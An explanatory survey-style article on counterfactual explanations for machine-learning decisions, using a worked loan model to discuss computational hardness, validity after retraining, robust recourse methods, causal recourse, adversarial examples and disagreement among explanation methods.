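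Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For example, a model with 30 yes/no features might approve anyone with at least six of them, and also anyone with one secret combination of five. If an applicant with none of the features wants the smallest change that would get her approved, only queries with exactly five features help. There are 142,506 such combinations, so she needs about 71,000 queries for an even chance of finding the right one.

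The choice of queries can also affect how many are needed. If one of 1,000 yes/no features decides everything, a search that changes one feature at a time may need about 1,000 queries. Switching on half the features at once, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, takes about ten. Blanc and colleagues prove that any search limited to single-feature steps has this weakness.

### Models that are hard for everyone

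Some models are difficult even with full internal access. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collect the known results and add new ones. Finding the best counterfactual is easy, in the sense that the time grows only polynomially, for these models:

- a single perceptron, which is a linear classifier like the loan model
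- a single decision tree
- a free binary decision diagram, which resembles a decision tree whose branches can rejoin
- a monotone model, if "best" means only that no part of the change can be dropped.

This result doesn't conflict with the bound from Blanc and colleagues because of the qualification in the last item. To find a change with no unnecessary parts, one can set every feature to its most favourable value, then restore the original values one by one, keeping each that doesn't lead to a refusal. That takes about one query per feature, but another change might involve fewer features.

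The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and for graph neural networks, which process data about connected items. It is also NP-hard for ensembles, including those made of perceptrons or decision diagrams, even though it is easy for each member alone. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the decision of the most similar known cases, the problem is hard when the features are yes/no. When the features are continuous, it is easy with Euclidean distance but hard with summed distance. Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can make the problem hard even for a single perceptron, if plausibility is tested with a neural network.

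Artelt and colleagues' new theorems show that even approximating the best counterfactual is hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models. They use the objective from Wachter and colleagues, which combines the gap to the target score with the size of the change. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum. The proofs encode a logic puzzle in the model, so a fast algorithm with such a guarantee would also solve the puzzle.

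These worst-case results are compatible with solvers finding exact answers for many real tree ensembles in seconds. The new theorems cover only yes/no inputs, and the paper describes continuous features as largely unexplored.

The hardness results also apply to people with only query access, because someone who holds the model can answer their own queries and so could use any fast query-based search. But some problems that are easy for someone who can see the model are hard with queries alone. For example, if a decision tree has 20 yes/no questions and approves only one combination of answers, someone limited to queries may have to try more than a million combinations to find the one that anyone who can see the tree could read off it.

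Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to settle for a useful counterfactual instead of the closest one. A lender that does so should not describe the counterfactual as the "smallest change" in its letters.

### What "model-agnostic" leaves out

Papers often call methods like these model-agnostic, which Brughmans and colleagues explain as using the model only to turn inputs into outputs. MACE is an exception because it needs the complete model. The term describes only what access to the model a method needs, so someone outside the company may still be unable to run a model-agnostic method. Brughmans and colleagues note that all the methods in their comparison, including NICE and DiCE, need the training data and the model's scores, neither of which an applicant normally sees.

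| Method | What it needs besides decisions | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | Features scaled to a common range | 10,000 per shell |
| CERTIFAI | Sensible limits for each feature, and training data for the usual distance measure | 150,000 for a diabetes model, 500,000 for an income model, 30 million for images of digits |
| MOC | Predicted probabilities and observed cases | 3,500 |
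| NICE | Scores, and past cases with their true outcomes | At most 210 if 20 features differ, plus the model's decisions on the past cases |
| DiCE, random mode | Permitted ranges and categories | One per random copy in each round |

The figures for CERTIFAI and MOC are the number of candidates times the number of generations, assuming one query per candidate in each generation. The figure for NICE comes from a formula in *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025) for a search that continues until it has copied every feature. Growing Spheres can need far more than one shell. Laugel and colleagues made their shells 0.001 units thick, so reaching a boundary 0.1 units away would take about a million queries.

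Information beyond the query results also matters. Without limits on feature values, CERTIFAI's counterfactual for one person in the diabetes data reduced her body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which Sharma and colleagues describe as not feasible. NICE requires data on which past applicants repaid their loans, because it copies feature values only from cases the model classified correctly.

A lender can supply all of this from its own records and run millions of queries on its own computers. A researcher who can submit one query a second through a public application form would need about an hour for MOC's 3,500 queries, nearly two days for CERTIFAI's diabetes example and almost a year for its images. She would also have to find another source for the ranges and for the past cases that some methods need.

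## Validity: for which model, and for how long

A counterfactual x' is valid for a model f if f returns the promised decision when run again on x'. This definition covers only that exact input and model, so a lender that rounds the input or retrains the model can make a valid counterfactual invalid without noticing.

### Testing what the letter actually tells her

One counterfactual for the loan applicant was about €8,721 more income, 2.09 more years in her job and €4,360 less debt. Most lenders would round those figures in a letter, for example to €8,700, 2 years and €4,400. The rounded changes add 0.435 + 0.6 + 0.44 = 1.475 points. She needs 1.5, so the model would still refuse her.

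Rounding every change up, to €8,800, 2.1 years and €4,400, gives 1.51 points, which is enough. Rounding up works because more income, more tenure and less debt always raise the score in this model. In a neural network or a tree ensemble, a slightly larger change can be worse than a smaller one, so the provider has to run the model again on the rounded figures.

A validity check also has to run the real model. Some methods fit a simple linear model to a neural network's behaviour near the applicant, usually with a tool called LIME, and search the linear model instead of the network. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) combined LIME with Ustun and colleagues' integer program on German credit data. When they measured the size of a change by summed distance, only 16% of the recommendations were valid for the network itself.

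A letter's validity also depends on what is assumed about the features it leaves out. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* calls an explanation weakly valid if the decision changes when those features keep the applicant's own values, and strongly valid if it changes whatever their values are. "With an income of €60,000, you would have been approved" is only weakly valid, because someone with that income, 2 years in the job and €20,000 of debt scores −1.4 and would still be refused. The paper proves that no method can give every applicant a strongly valid explanation made up only of values that differ from her own, so weak validity is the sensible default.

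### After the model changes

Suppose the lender retrains its model and the constant moves from −3 to −3.1. Every counterfactual on the old boundary, including the two simplest (€30,000 more income or 5 more years), scored exactly 0 and now scores −0.1, which is too low for approval. Raising the approval threshold from 0 to 0.1 would also invalidate them.

The applicant's letter still correctly tells her what the model that refused her in March would have done, but it stopped working as advice when the model was retrained in June. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) distinguishes whether a counterfactual is valid for the original model from whether it still holds after the model changes.

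Many counterfactuals don't remain valid when a model is retrained on different data. Upadhyay and colleagues trained one model on an original dataset and a second on a shifted version, then tested the first model's counterfactuals on the second. They used credit data before and after coding errors were corrected, small-business loans made between 1989 and 2012, and data on students from two Portuguese schools. With logistic regression, between 29% and 54% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid, depending on the dataset. For Ustun and colleagues' method, which looks for the easiest change, between 16% and 53% did.

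A counterfactual can fail when a model is retrained, even on the same data. Neural network training usually starts from random weights, so two runs can produce equally accurate networks that give some people different decisions, which researchers call model multiplicity. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, a new random start changed only 4.57% of test decisions on average, yet on breast-cancer data only half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid. This is probably because searches for small changes end near the decision boundary, where equally accurate models tend to differ.

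The loan model could have an equally accurate rival:

score = 0.06 × income + 0.2 × years in job − 0.1 × debt − 3.1

This model also gives the applicant a score of −1.5. With €30,000 more income, she would score 0.3 and be approved, but with 5 more years in her job she would score −0.5 and be refused again. The lender can't choose between the two models on accuracy, so whether "stay five more years" is good advice depends on which model training happened to produce.

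Some providers combine several models into one decision, for example by a vote. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) points out that a counterfactual for the combined decision may fail on some of the individual models. A counterfactual that is valid for every model should stay valid longer, but finding one is NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks.

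### When the applicant misses the mark

People rarely achieve the exact figures in a letter. The survey by Jiang and colleagues gives the example of a recommended salary increase of £5,342.04, which an employee has little chance of matching exactly. In the loan model, a raise of €29,500 instead of €30,000 leaves the applicant with a score of −0.025, so the lender refuses her.

Researchers use the invalidation rate to measure how often people who follow a counterfactual slightly inaccurately don't get the promised decision. Suppose a model approves applicants who earn at least €30,000, and an applicant's actual income varies around her target following a bell curve with a standard deviation of €1,000. She fails half the time if she aims for €30,000, but about 2% of the time if she aims for €32,000. Since a lower invalidation rate requires a bigger change, some methods let the person choose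 an acceptable rate.

Exceeding the suggested value is harmless in the loan model, but other models can approve a small range of values and refuse those just above it. The survey describes an applicant who learns that an income of £55,000 would be enough, earns £55,100 and is refused. She might reasonably wonder whether the explanation told her anything about how the model makes decisions.

The extra €2,000 adds 0.1 points, exactly enough to offset the retrained constant, so it can't also cover a shortfall in her raise. If the constant falls to −3.1 and her raise is €500 short of the new target, she is refused again.

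### Buying durability with distance

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, like the one DiCE uses. With a margin of 0.5 points in the loan model, the applicant would need another €10,000 of income or another 20 months in her job. In complicated models, a high score may not be enough, because slightly different inputs can score much lower. Some methods therefore also require neighbouring inputs to score well.

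Upadhyay and colleagues instead choose the counterfactual by its performance under the worst model change they consider plausible. Their method, ROAR (robust algorithmic recourse), solves

minimise over x' [ max over δ in Δ of loss(f_{w+δ}(x')) + λ · d(x, x') ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, Δ is the set of weight changes the provider wants to guard against, and the loss is high when the changed model would reject x'. The algorithm finds the weight change in Δ that most increases the loss for the current x', moves x' a small step to lower the loss under that change, and repeats.

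For the loan model, we can work out the worst case by hand. Measure each feature in median absolute deviations, as before, and let each weight and the constant move by up to 0.05. In the original units, the harshest model is then

score = 0.045 × income + 0.275 × years in job − 0.11 × debt − 3.05

Five more years would leave the applicant at −0.435. She would need about 6.6 more years, or €40,200 more income instead of €30,000. Either increase must be about a third larger to protect against this set of changes.

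In the logistic-regression tests, 94% of ROAR's counterfactuals remained valid on the credit data, 98% on the business loans and 67% on the student data. They were about three times as far from the original inputs as those from Wachter and colleagues' method on the credit data (3.13 against 1.02), and 30% farther on the student data. On the business loans they were closer (3.14 against 3.57), though those from Ustun and colleagues' method were closer still, at 1.50. ROAR's steps may not reach the best solution to its own worst-case problem, and *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) tries to find that solution.

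ROAR also doesn't prove that its counterfactuals will survive every change in Δ. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that provides this proof for its own counterfactuals. It replaces each weight with an interval, such as 0.45 to 0.55, and uses a mixed-integer solver to compute a lower limit on the score that x' could get from any combination of weights in those intervals. If that limit is high enough for approval, x' is certified. If not, the search continues further from the boundary.

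In a test on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, only 22% of the exact nearest counterfactuals survived retraining across 15 retrained networks. Their average distance was 0.014. The certified counterfactuals all survived, at a distance of 0.031 when each weight could move by 0.02 and 0.049 when it could move by 0.04, roughly two to four times as far as the nearest ones. ROAR's also all survived, but at 0.454, more than thirty times as far as the nearest ones. However, certification requires the full model and is NP-complete, and in this test the certified counterfactuals resembled real applicants less than the nearest ones did.

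### Which change, exactly?

A certificate covers only the changes in its intervals, and a lender that retrains from scratch may get a model far outside them. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods and two ordinary methods against the same changed models. For each of four datasets they trained five networks and made 200 altered versions of each. The alterations included small random shifts in the weights, new random starts, added or deleted data, flipped labels and different architectures.

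Small shifts in a model's weights changed 0.95% of its test decisions on average, while retraining on resampled data changed 4.92%. A method called APΔS gives a probabilistic guarantee that counterfactuals stay valid under small random weight shifts. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid under such shifts, but only 11% did when the model was retrained from a new random start.

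Widening the guarantee to cover full retraining may not be practical. Two networks can make nearly the same decisions with very different weights, because they can arrange the same calculation differently. When Kostrzewa and Zięba set the range for APΔS from independently trained networks, the method found no counterfactual for any case they tried.

The results on HELOC show how much each method would require the applicant to change. The third column gives the share of requests that produced a counterfactual valid for the original model and, on average, for the changed ones. Distance is the average change per feature, in median absolute deviations, so it isn't comparable with the distances above.

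| Method | How it tries to survive a change | Valid before and after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | No protection | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | Random small weight shifts | 93.8% | 0.363 |
| ROAR with LIME | Worst case for a local linear model | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| Nearest approved past case | No protection | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| BetaRCE | Tests on 32 retrained models | 97.7% | 0.920 |
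| RNCE | Past cases with an interval certificate | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, standard setting | High, steady scores nearby | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | The same, with a higher threshold | 100.0% | 1.367 |

On this dataset, near-complete protection roughly doubled the distance, but more distant answers did not always survive more often. The nearest approved past case was almost as far away as RobX's standard answer and survived much less often, while APΔS gave answers that were closer than the gradient search's and survived more often. The strict version of RobX gave answers 43% further away than the standard version's, with no measurable benefit.

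RobX, which has the best survival rate in this benchmark, needs only the model's scores and some past cases, whereas the interval certificates need the model's weights. However, RobX offers no proof for any particular applicant. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) criticises it for assuming that the model's scores are well calibrated (that they match real frequencies) and for needing careful tuning on each dataset. BetaRCE avoids the calibration assumption but has to query a set of models for every candidate. Newer guarantees also depend on a stated limit. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) places counterfactuals deep inside the approved region as a "safety buffer", and its proof holds for a given magnitude of model change.

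All these methods require the applicant to do more so that the lender can remain free to change its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest putting the burden on the lender instead. It could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period, or to keep using the old model for that person. The applicant then doesn't have to go any further than the original counterfactual. The period has to be long enough for the applicant to follow the advice, since an offer that expires after two years is useless to someone who has to stay in her job for five.

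### Approval without improvement

A lender might hesitate to make that promise because it uses the model only to predict who will repay. Suppose the applicant borrows €6,000 from a relative to pay off her recorded debt. Her recorded debt falls to zero and her score rises by 0.6 points, but she still owes €6,000 and is no more likely to repay the new loan. If she also earns €18,000 more, the model approves her, partly because of a debt transfer that did not improve her finances.

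König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the thing it predicts changes. In one of their examples, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. An infected visitor could get past the model by taking cough drops, but would still be infected. König et al. argue that a provider who guarantees approval after such a change makes a "binding commitment to misclassification".

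Their alternative looks for the cheapest action a that gives the person a good chance of really qualifying:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(qualified after a | x) ≥ γ

If the model's scores match applicants' true chances of a good outcome on average, an applicant whose chance is γ after making the recommended changes will be approved with a probability of at least (γ − t) / (1 − t), where t is the approval threshold. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that probability is at least 90%.

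König and colleagues compared the approaches in four simulated settings where they knew the true causes. In the three where people could easily change a sign of the outcome instead of a cause, ordinary counterfactuals produced almost no improvement. In a hiring example, applicants following ordinary counterfactuals would polish their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while those following the improvement-focused method would get a degree or more experience. The improvement-focused advice took more effort to follow, but people who followed it were also much more likely to be accepted by other models trained on the same data. The main obstacle is that the method requires knowledge of what causes what, which lenders seldom have.

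Advice can also undermine itself when many people follow it. If rejected applicants start using tools that post code to GitHub every day, the next model will learn that this activity no longer indicates skill, and those applicants will have wasted their effort. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, simulated this by retraining models on a mixture of old applicants and people who had followed the advice. In a college-admissions setting, the acceptance rate after retraining fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, but stayed the same among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The size of the drop partly reflects the simulation's assumption, made in every setting, that the superficial change was easier than the real one.

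Even advice to make a real improvement can fail once the model is retrained. In another of their examples, the applicants whom the model rejects tend to be less able to work independently, a trait the model can't observe directly. When these applicants get degrees, a degree becomes weaker evidence that someone can work independently. If they make up just 20% of the new training data, the next model rejects everyone with a degree and an active GitHub profile, including people the previous model would have accepted.

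### What an explanation owes the applicant

Under Wachter and colleagues' definition, a counterfactual explanation only has to be true of the model. They write that such statements describe beliefs that "need not reflect reality". This narrow scope keeps the statements easy to test.

A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision also helps people who want to challenge it. König and colleagues (2022) describe a woman whom a model keeps out of an event because it associates her country of origin with Covid. Changing her origin on the form wouldn't make her less infectious, so improvement-focused advice would never mention it. But she needs to know that her origin affected the decision in order to contest it.

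The opposing view is based on how people use the letter. Someone who reads "with five more years in your job, you would have been approved" may turn down a better job because of it. Wachter and colleagues themselves list getting a better decision in future as one purpose of a counterfactual. If the provider expects people to act on the statement, it seems fair to ask that doing so help them both in the next decision and in their actual situation. König and colleagues, however, accept that gaming a model may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

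These views conflict mainly when one sentence has to both explain the refusal and advise the applicant. A lender could instead explain the refusal with a counterfactual that is valid for the model used in that decision, whether or not the change would help her repay. It could give advice separately, with an expiry date and an estimated chance of approval. One query to an archived copy of the March model would test the explanation. Testing whether the advice leads to repayment would require data on what happened to borrowers who followed it.

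## Minimality, plausibility and feasibility

A valid counterfactual can still be a poor explanation. A good one should also be minimal, meaning that it changes no more than it needs to; plausible, meaning that it resembles inputs that occur in reality; and feasible, meaning that the person could make the change. These standards often conflict, and the model alone doesn't determine how to apply them.

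### Smallest by which measure?

Unnecessary changes mislead people. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have been approved with €30,000 more income and €1,000 less debt. This counterfactual is valid, but she may wrongly conclude that the extra income alone wouldn't have been enough. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a more troubling case, in which two counterfactuals for a refused woman are identical except that the more distant one also changes her gender to male. If she sees only that one, she will think her gender counted against her, even though it made no difference.

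Dropping the unnecessary parts of a change still leaves many candidates, and choosing among them requires a distance measure. For the loan applicant, the smallest change is five more years in the job under summed distance, but a mixture of more income, more tenure and less debt under Euclidean distance. Counting changed features produces a tie between €30,000 more income and five more years in the job, since each changes one feature. The count also doesn't reflect the size of a change, so a raise of €1 million would tie with them.

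Even a single fixed distance measure may not give a unique closest counterfactual. If the lender used summed distance and treated €6,000 of income as equal to a year in the job, then a counterfactual with €30,000 more income would be as far away as one with five more years in the job. Every mixture of the two, such as €12,000 more income and three more years, would also be the same distance away.

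The number of features a counterfactual changes depends heavily on the method. Ignatiev and colleagues ran three methods on 200 cases from a dataset of radar readings. On average, DiCE's counterfactuals changed 2.2 features, those from Growing Spheres changed 14, and those from Wachter and colleagues' method changed 30. A change across 30 features can be small in Euclidean distance, but few people could make sense of it. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful, and suggest that several different counterfactuals may often serve people better.

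### Explanations and adversarial examples

The nearest input across the decision boundary may be one that the model misclassifies. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In one well-known case, an image classifier classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Attackers can find adversarial examples by solving the same optimisation problem that Wachter and colleagues use to generate explanations.

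Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to what the features mean to people. A reader can understand a change in income, for example, but not a change in scattered pixels.

Freiesleben disagrees, and asks us to imagine an image classifier that never makes a mistake. We could still ask how a picture of a 3 would have to differ for the classifier to call it a 9, so counterfactuals exist for this classifier. Adversarial examples don't, because nothing fools it. He therefore defines the two differently:

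- A counterfactual to x is an input c with the smallest possible distance d(c, x) such that f(c) ≠ f(x).
- An adversarial example to x is an input a with d(a, x) < ε and f(a) ≠ f(x), where f(a) is also the wrong answer for a.

The second definition requires an error, but the input only has to be within some limit ε of the original. An attacker does not need the nearest such input and may prefer a more distant one because it is more likely to fool other models too. In Freiesleben's loan example, a bank asks applicants how many pets they have, and one applicant gets the loan by declaring two more than she owns.

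He also explains why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images and usable explanations for loan data. Training images cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. A nearby image that gets a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's predictions for such images are unreliable. Loan data has fewer features, with simpler relationships between them, and developers often add constraints that keep the search near real cases.

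Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ. This is compatible with Freiesleben's distinction, which depends on whether the model's answer is correct, not on how the input was found. But it means that nobody can distinguish an explanation from an adversarial example just by running the model; someone has to know the correct answer for x'. Anyone can see that a turtle isn't a rifle. Freiesleben's criterion, though clear in principle, is hard to apply to a loan, because nobody can look at a hypothetical applicant with seven years in her job and see whether she would repay.

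Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test that needs only correct labels for past cases. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired decision but which contains no correctly classified training case.

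To find such pockets, the researchers sampled many points around an input, out to the nearest correctly classified case with the other decision. They linked neighbouring points that got that decision into chains, then widened the search to see whether each chain reached a real case. Across four datasets, 29% to 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the counterfactuals around an input were unjustified.

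Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs most at risk, those where over a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. As few as 63% of the results were justified on a small dataset of iris flowers, compared with 94% to 98% on the reoffending data. Some methods may have done slightly better because they don't simply look for the closest point, which suggests that getting a justified counterfactual can mean accepting one farther from the input.

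Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because all points on one side of its flat boundary are connected. The same is true of the loan model, as long as at least one approved applicant in the training data repaid. But the model also approves someone with no income, 12 years in her job and €6,000 of debt, who scores exactly 0. This counterfactual is justified but absurd, so although the justification test can detect an isolated region that no real case supports, passing it doesn't make a counterfactual plausible.

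### Plausible for someone, impossible for her

A change can be realistic in general but out of reach for the person concerned. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a credit score. The data may well contain someone who resembles the applicant but has a higher credit score, so the counterfactual is plausible. But the applicant can't change her score directly, only do other things that might raise it.

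Some researchers separate three kinds of features: those nobody can change, such as race; those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and those a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance.

In the loan model, the applicant could try to make up her whole shortfall by reducing her debt. Each €1,000 reduction adds 0.1 points, so she would need to reduce it by €15,000. She owes €6,000, so this would leave her with a debt of −€9,000. A solver without a constraint that keeps debt at or above zero would return this as a valid counterfactual.

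Five more years in the job looks more reasonable, but she will also be five years older by then. That doesn't matter here because the model ignores age. Suppose instead that the lender's model gave her the same score of −1.5 today but subtracted 0.05 points for each further year of age. The counterfactual "five more years in your job at your present age" would still be valid, but she could not achieve it. She would gain a net 0.25 points each year, so she would need six years.

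### When one change causes another

Karimi and colleagues build such side effects into the search. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in her account. It approves a loan when

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

Her total is $200,000. Ordinary counterfactuals would tell her to earn $100,000 or to have $30,000 in the bank. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that

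balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The method works out the effect of a raise to $85,000 in three steps:

1. Find U from her present situation. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so U is $2,500.
2. Set her salary to $85,000 and keep U the same.
3. Recalculate what depends on salary. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is now $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000, which is enough. She needs a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 in the ordinary counterfactual, because the raise also increases her savings. To match the ordinary counterfactual exactly, she would have to earn $100,000 and keep her balance at $25,000 despite the higher income.

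In general, the method looks for the cheapest set of actions A:

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) being the desired decision

Here h is the model and x_A is the person's situation after the actions and all their consequences. In the bank example, x_A is farther from the original input than the counterfactual with $5,000 more in the bank, because both features change. Yet reaching x_A takes about half as much effort by Karimi and colleagues' measure. The easiest action therefore may not lead to the nearest counterfactual.

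Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. If a farming team moves its rice paddy 100 metres higher to improve the yield, the temperature drops by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that making exactly the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those changes affect no other features.

They also tested the method on 50 people with unfavourable predictions in German credit data. Ordinary counterfactuals led to actions that took 39% more effort on average with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. For one man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. These reductions depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and assume that their causal model, whose equations they fitted by linear regression,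 is right.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) sorts methods by how much causal knowledge they require. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that no one can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, which specifies which features affect which and by exactly how much. A later, probabilistic method finds actions that work with high probability and needs only the causal graph, which records what affects what. But even the graph is rarely known for the features in a credit file.

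Advice based on a causal model can fail if the model is slightly wrong. If the woman in the bank example saves only 10% of her raise, a salary of $85,000 gives her a balance of $26,000 and a total of $215,000, so the bank refuses her again. She would have needed a raise of about $16,700. Advice that ignores causes can also fail, as in the example of the applicant who changed jobs for a higher income.

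### What the lender can't know about her

Better causal knowledge would tell the lender what an action leads to, but not how hard it is for this particular applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations rest on four assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- Each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action.
- The training data is enough to put different features on a common scale.
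- The decision can be treated separately from the rest of the person's life.
- The model is stable, never penalises movement in the recommended direction, and gives only yes-or-no answers.

Choosing a distance means choosing a scale for comparing changes in different features. Suppose someone could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in her job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait. If she needs the money now and has a better-paid offer, income is more useful to mention. The spread of incomes in the training data has no bearing on which change suits her better. Barocas and colleagues say the sensible scale would be the money, effort or time each change would take her, which differs from person to person.

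How useful a counterfactual is also depends on the applicant's other plans. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay in her current job just because a longer employment record would have got her the loan. And a counterfactual that leads to a high-interest loan doesn't help an applicant who only wants a loan at a low rate.

The lender could try to learn more about her. It would need to know whether she is ill, has a new baby, cares for a relative or plans to study. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices. People give lawyers private information and let them make decisions, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally don't.

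The lender could also show the applicant several counterfactuals, or let her try out changes herself, and leave the choice to her. This seems better, since she knows her own circumstances, but it reveals more of the model. From "€30,000 more income" and "5 more years in your job", she can work out that each year counts as much as €6,000 of income. With enough such statements, she could reconstruct the whole model, which the lender wanted to keep secret.

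Choosing changes that are easy to make can also hide a reason for the decision, such as race, and can leave the applicant believing that she had control over the outcome.

### Nine axioms and five kinds of explanation

Perhaps a few reasonable requirements could narrow all this down to one right answer. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* takes this approach, treating an explanation as a set of feature values and stating nine requirements, or axioms, for methods that produce explanations:

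- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: inputs with the same decision get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: an explanation lists only values the input already has. (This has nothing to do with what a person can achieve.)
- Coreness: it lists only values that every input with that decision has.
- Sceptical validity: if all the listed values change, whatever they change to, and nothing else does, the decision changes.
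- Novelty: it lists only values the input doesn't have.
- Strong validity: any input with the listed values gets a different decision.
- Weak validity: putting the listed values into the original input changes its decision.

No method can satisfy all nine. Success is incompatible with each of these combinations:

- non-triviality and coreness
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- feasibility and weak validity
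- novelty and strong validity
- non-triviality and any two of equivalence, feasibility and novelty.

The last item covers three combinations, so there are seven in all. The loan model illustrates the conflict between equivalence and novelty. Equivalence would require the same explanation for every refused applicant, and novelty would require it to list only values that none of them has. But the lender refuses some people with high incomes because of their debts, and some with long tenure because of their incomes. Between them, refused applicants can have any ordinary value of any feature, so there are no new values to list.

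All other combinations of axioms are possible, except those that ignore a logical link between them, such as requiring strong validity without weak validity. Every conflict involves the success axiom, so a method that need not always return an explanation can satisfy the other eight, at least by never returning one.

The axioms produce five families of methods. The paper illustrates them with a model that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach in hot weather. It picks the mountain when the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or when it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

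| Kind of explanation | Example | Defining axioms | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | "If it hadn't been hot, the choice wouldn't have been the beach", whatever the friend likes | Coreness, non-triviality | No |
| Local necessary reason | "If it hadn't been mild, the choice wouldn't have been the mountain", for a climber | Feasibility, sceptical validity | No |
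| Global sufficient reason | "If it had been freezing and she liked climbing, the choice wouldn't have been the mountain", even if she already likes climbing | Strong validity | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | "If it had been hot, the choice wouldn't have been the cinema", for a reader on a freezing day | Novelty, strong validity | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | "If she had liked skiing, the choice wouldn't have been the cinema", for a reader on a freezing day | Novelty, weak validity | Yes |

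The skiing explanation is "credulous" because it works only in her situation. On a mild day, the model sends skiers to the cinema too.

Nearly all existing counterfactual methods belong to this last family, including every method that picks the nearest input by some distance. "With €30,000 more income, we would have approved your loan" is an explanation of this kind. The paper proves that a method satisfies success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it ranks all candidates, places the new and valid ones above the rest, and returns the top one. The axioms don't determine the order among the valid candidates. A lender that ranks by summed distance and one that ranks by Euclidean distance both satisfy them, but can give the same applicant different explanations.

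### Ten methods, one person

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much explanations differ in practice. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets. For 200 cases per dataset, they ran ten counterfactual methods (including DiCE and four versions of NICE), plus SHAP and the rule-based method Anchors. This produced 192,000 explanations.

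In one case, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow working in local government would earn less than $50,000 a year. One version of NICE changed only her capital gains, from $0 to $8,614. DiCE changed her age to 50 and her capital gains to $28,533. GeCo changed her age to 17, her marital status to married, and her race. SEDC turned her into a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married and whose family role was "wife". One method found no counterfactual. Together, the other nine changed every feature except capital losses.

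Brughmans and colleagues found that, on average, at least one of the ten methods left out any given feature in 99.6% of cases. The share of features that appeared in at least one explanation was 62.1% for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks. Someone who can choose the method can therefore keep almost any given feature out of an explanation, and for most features can also choose to include it.

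The 99.6% figure is less surprising than it sounds because short explanations leave out most features. The version of NICE that changes the fewest features omitted about 85% of them by itself. The figure also doesn't show how often the omitted feature had mattered to the decision. The share of features that someone can include is better evidence of real disagreement, and it ranged from about 20% on a chess dataset to 100% on several others.

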